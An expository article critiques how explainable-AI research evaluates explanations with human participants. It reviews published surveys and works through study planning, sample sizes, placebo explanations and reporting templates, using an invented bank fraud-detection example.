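Two later reviews, which counted different things, also found that researchers often claim more than they test. Subramonyam and Hullman studied whether visualization tools help people improve machine learning models. They looked for cases in which someone learned something from a tool and acted on it, for example by correcting training labels or removing a layer from a neural network. Of the 52 papers they reviewed, 27 described at least one action that someone had actually carried out, but only 15 described one by an expert. In many of the others, the paper's own authors took the action in a demonstration. Only 19 papers, or 37 percent, described or measured what an action did to the model, usually as a change in accuracy.

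This gap differs from the one in the survey. A tool can pass a test of interpretability because users say they understand the model, yet never help anyone build a better model. Subramonyam and Hullman also found that researchers often relied on the same small group of experts during development and evaluation. These experts helped shape the tool they were judging, so their approval is weak evidence that other people would find it useful.

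Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) took a much larger sample in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the publication database Scopus and found 18,254 papers with terms related to explainable AI in their titles or abstracts. A second search, for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", narrowed these to 253, which they read. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7 percent of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

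The true share is probably much higher. The second search, as printed, would not pick up the phrase "user study", a common name for this kind of test. Suh and colleagues did not read the roughly 18,000 papers that the search left out, and counted them all as having no human evaluation. They cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. Conference papers may differ from the rest of the literature, but that rate is nearly thirty times the share Suh and colleagues found. They reply that even if their search missed nine out of ten papers with human evaluations, only 7 percent of papers in the field would have tested their methods on people.

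Their result for the papers they did read is more reliable. All 237 on-topic papers used terms that suggested human involvement, but 109 (46 percent) contained no human evaluation. Some of these only compared the method's output with labels people had produced earlier. Of the 128 that involved people, 13 omitted the number of participants, and many evaluated the method simply by asking participants whether they found it explainable.

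These percentages can't be compared directly because the reviews selected papers differently and counted different things. In the survey, 12 of the 33 papers that raised interpretability evaluated it, and it is a coincidence that this 36 percent is so close to the 37 percent from Subramonyam and Hullman. Sperrle and colleagues included only papers that had already tested a system on people, and recorded which properties those tests covered. Subramonyam and Hullman required some form of evaluation, which could be a demonstration by the authors, and looked for effects on the model. Suh and colleagues started from papers that mentioned explainable AI, whether or not they included an evaluation, and checked only whether a human test took place. A paper that tested an explanation on people could therefore count as a success for Suh and colleagues and still appear in the survey as one that never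 measured trust.

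## How should a study be planned and reported?

Sperrle and colleagues could not always tell from the surveyed papers who the participants were, what tasks or instructions they received, or what the researchers wanted to measure. They also report that 35 percent of the studies gave no training information. That figure probably combines studies that didn't train participants with studies that didn't mention training, because the results table codes 18 papers as "none", which could mean either. Readers need to know whether participants were trained, since people who have never used a tool may rate it poorly only because the interface confuses them.

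Comparisons can be just as unclear. Sun and colleagues found that experts were more confident in their diagnoses when using the team's fraud detection system, but according to the survey, the team did not elaborate on the baseline.

Sperrle and colleagues offer two remedies, a seven-point checklist for planning a study and a template for reporting one.

### The checklist, applied to an invented example

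Suppose a bank has a model that flags transactions as possible fraud. Its developers have added an explanation to each flag and want to test the explanations on the bank's analysts, who accept or reject every flag. (The bank and its numbers are invented.)

Sperrle and colleagues begin their checklist with the research questions and the choice between human-centered and algorithm-centered evaluation, because they could not tell what some papers aimed to evaluate. A team without a research question tends to collect general praise and decide afterwards what it shows. The bank wants to know whether explanations help analysts accept correct flags and reject wrong ones. It needs no analysts to check whether the explanations match what the model does. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar on experiment design at Dagstuhl in Germany, recommends making that check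 before any user study.

The team next decides what type of study to run, whether the results will be qualitative or quantitative, and how to analyze them. It should settle this early so that it doesn't record hours of interviews it has no method for analyzing. The bank chooses a lab experiment, counts decisions and interviews the analysts afterwards. If each analyst works both with and without explanations, the team needs two sets of flags of similar difficulty, because analysts may remember a case they have already judged. In one of the surveyed experiments, Sarkar and colleagues left at least three days between conditions to limit such learning effects. Studies of guidance have a similar difficulty because they need several independent problems that are equally hard for the same person.

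The third point covers what participants will do, what those tasks can measure, which dataset to use, and how to train participants and check that they understand. The bank picks 20 old flags that investigators have since resolved, 15 of them right and 5 wrong. Before the real task, analysts work through a few practice flags, so that a misread instruction isn't mistaken for a bad decision. The cases also have to be hard enough. Cai and colleagues, for example, tested a tool for pathologists on images that had received conflicting diagnoses.

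The fourth and fifth points are data collection and ethical clearance. The team works out what to record, how to protect privacy, whether European data protection law applies, whether the study needs ethical approval and how to obtain consent. Otherwise it could find out too late that it lacks the data it needs or isn't allowed to keep the data it has. At the bank, the team should take particular care over consent, since analysts may worry that their managers will see their mistakes.

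The sixth point covers how the team will ensure that participants have expertise and diverse backgrounds, whom it will exclude, and whether it will pay participants. This guards against testing a tool on whoever is available and then generalizing to everyone. The bank should exclude analysts who helped design the explanations. Finally, the checklist covers how others could reproduce the results and whether the team will publish them. The bank can't release customers' transactions, but it could release its instructions and questionnaires if it plans for this before participants sign their consent forms.

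### More acceptance, but no better decisions

Suppose a typical analyst in the bank's study produces these results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right flags accepted (of 15) | 12 | 14 |
| Wrong flags accepted (of 5) | 2 | 4 |
| All flags accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 20) | 15 | 15 |

A decision is correct if the analyst accepts a right flag or rejects a wrong one. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 12 right flags and rejects 3 wrong ones, for 15 correct decisions. With explanations, the analyst accepts 14 right flags and rejects 1 wrong one, which is also 15. If the team counted only acceptance, it would report a rise from 14 to 18 accepted flags and might conclude that explanations build trust. But an analyst who accepted all 20 flags without reading them would also make 15 correct decisions.

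With the explanations, the analyst misses one fraud instead of three but wrongly accepts four flags instead of two. If a missed fraud costs the bank more than a false accusation, the change is worthwhile. But the analyst has become worse at telling right flags from wrong ones. Without explanations, the analyst accepted 80 percent of right flags and 40 percent of wrong ones. With them, the rates are 93 and 80 percent, so the gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 13.

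A study of trust should therefore report results for right and wrong outputs separately. Stumpf and colleagues recommend this in their design for a hospital study where nurses choose a patient for intensive care before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Following a wrong recommendation counts as overreliance, and ignoring a right one as underreliance. They also distinguish reliance, which researchers can observe, from trust, which may or may not be the reason for it. An analyst might accept flags because of a deadline, so the bank would also need to ask about trust.

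Studies with real fraud analysts have produced disappointing results too. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes experiments that compared popular explanation methods with a baseline in which people saw only the model's prediction. It reports that none of the three methods tested on fraud analysts improved their decisions. Those methods, LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The study was hard to organize because the analysts had to take time away from their regular work.

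### When there is no right answer

The bank can count correct decisions because investigators later established which flags were right. Many tasks have no such ground truth. A topic model, for example, sorts documents into themes, and a historian and a journalist may reasonably want different themes from the same documents.

El-Assady and colleagues dealt with this problem in three papers published from 2018 to 2020, each presenting a tool for refining topic models. One tool learns progressively from data scientists' feedback. Another lets machine learning experts see the effect of a change before applying it, and the third lets domain experts teach the model what they know. The survey describes similar two-stage evaluations of all three tools, using the same documents. In the first stage, experts refined a model in pair analytics sessions. In the second, independent annotators rated the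 refined and unrefined results without knowing which was which.

Blind rating removes some sources of bias because the annotators did not help refine the model and have no developer present whom they might want to please. If they prefer the refined topics, neither politeness nor the novelty of the tool is likely to explain the preference.

The design has two limits. Annotators judge by their own intuition, so they may give a low rating to a theme the historian needed. Comparing refined with unrefined results also can't show that a particular tool caused the improvement, because the same experts might have done as well with a plain list of topics and an edit button. Stumpf and colleagues similarly argue that to show that explanations help people improve a model, researchers must compare improvement with and without them. A stronger version of the topic-model design would add experts who use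 a simpler tool, then have annotators rate all the results blind.

The number of experts also matters. The 2020 preprint by Sperrle and colleagues lists six participants for each of three El-Assady systems, apparently the ones discussed here. Having a hundred annotators rate six refined models could give very precise ratings, but would reveal little about what a seventh expert would produce. According to the survey, all three studies had three groups of experts and treated expertise as a study condition, although its table codes only the 2018 paper that way. With six participants, three groups would average two people each, too few to isolate the effect of expertise.

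### What the checklist leaves out

The checklist has no item for a baseline, a justified sample size or a placebo explanation. The reporting template has a line for conditions and controls, but a team that first sees it while writing up its results can no longer add a control group.

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analyzed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. They conclude that most of the studies lack reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that they poorly represent real users and settings.

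Sometimes a fair baseline is hard to find. Wang and colleagues, who built one of the surveyed tools, said that no existing system was similar enough to compare with theirs, so they studied how people used their tool instead. This problem rarely applies to explanations, because researchers can usually switch them off and leave the rest of the tool unchanged.

For sample size, Stumpf and colleagues suggest power analysis, which calculates how many observations a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Suppose analysts accept 40 percent of wrong flags when they see no explanations, and the bank wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent with explanations, at the usual 5 percent significance level. With separate groups, it needs about 97 decisions on wrong flags in each. If each analyst sees five wrong flags, that means 20 analysts per group, and probably more,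 because one person's decisions tend to be similar. A bank with only eight analysts should therefore look for large effects or limit the study to finding faults.

Few researchers had much experience with such studies when the survey appeared in 2021. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counted 220 papers with user studies of explainable AI published between January 2012 and July 2022, and 190 of them came out in 2020 or later.

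### Placebo explanations

The case for a placebo goes back to an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people about to use a library copier. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 percent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent if the researcher gave the empty reason of having to make copies.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the algorithm needed certain details because they were necessary for the algorithm. Both groups with explanations gave higher median ratings than the group without on all but one of the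 trust questions. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

With only ten people in each group, a difference of four to none gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The placebo also had some content, since it told participants that the recommended meal would bring the best result. The four who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to this promise rather than to the presence of a reason.

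Eiband and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should consider a placebic baseline, so they can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) goes further, arguing that a control group without explanations is a flawed baseline because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction.

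Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer participants followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. *Beyond Satisfaction* reports that people learning from chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones.

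The bank could add a third group of analysts, whose flags come with the sentence "The system flagged this transaction because it met the criteria for flagging." If these analysts also accept 18 of 20 flags, the content of the real explanations probably contributed little to the increase. The drawback is that a third group requires 50% more analysts, and analysts are scarce.

### Reporting the results

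The template adapts a form for crowdsourced visualization experiments, published in 2018 by Borgo, one of the survey's authors, and colleagues. Researchers can fill it in and attach it to their paper. It covers the study setup, research objectives, procedure, tasks, data, participants, analysis and findings. Most entries are boxes to tick or short blanks, so a reader can quickly see whether each participant tried every condition, how long the training lasted, or whether the raw data are available.

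Tick boxes work less well for ideas such as trust, because an author can tick "trustworthiness" without defining it or giving the question that participants answered. Sperrle and colleagues ask for definitions in the advice that accompanies the template, but the template has no space for them. They also urge authors to state a study's limitations and the properties it did not test, but the template has no entry for either.

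Some of the survey's advice conflicts with participants' privacy. It recommends reporting their age and gender and where they were born, grew up and live. These details are useful in a study of 200 strangers, but colleagues could use them to identify everyone in a study of six analysts at a named bank. Researchers running small studies may have to report ranges or leave out some details.

Subramonyam and Hullman extend earlier reporting guidelines, including the survey's, with seven additions. They ask authors to report:

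- every dataset used in examples and evaluations;
- limits on scale and memory;
- how long users need to learn the system;
- where users became confused or failed;
- measurements of the model and its deployment before and after any change the tool inspired;
- the settings used to process data, and how the authors chose them;
- how much time and effort the authors spent finding the insights they present.

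The last item is the most unusual. If the bank's developers show one flag that an explanation helped resolve, readers should know whether they found it in ten minutes or after searching 500 cases. Subramonyam and Hullman call their suggestions tentative because they did not test whether such rules improve research.

Sperrle and colleagues also call for a venue devoted to evaluations, more respect for replication studies, and reviewers who value candid accounts of limitations. They suggest splitting the evaluation of a complex system across several papers. One might report a large test of the interface and another a case study with experts. This would give each study enough room, but a team could publish the favorable results first and never finish the other studies, so the first paper should list what remains untested.

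### The Dagstuhl seminar

The 2025 seminar addressed several of the same problems. Its 20 listed participants include none of the survey's seven authors, and its report does not cite the survey. Stumpf and colleagues define properties such as fidelity, understanding and reliance, suggest ways to measure them, and work through study designs for medical imaging, hiring and intensive care. Two of these designs explicitly include a baseline without explanations, which the survey's checklist does not.

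For a study with 20 medical images, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues suggest that the model make three mistakes, because more could quickly destroy participants' trust. But three mistakes provide little evidence about each participant's overreliance, so a study that focuses on overreliance needs more images or more people.

At the time of the seminar, the field still lacked the shared vocabulary that Sperrle and colleagues had asked for in 2021. Timo Speith gave a talk there describing a review of 160 publications that had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. Careful reporting also remains difficult, even for specialists. In the seminar's intensive care example, the nurse chooses among five patients in one passage and ten in another.
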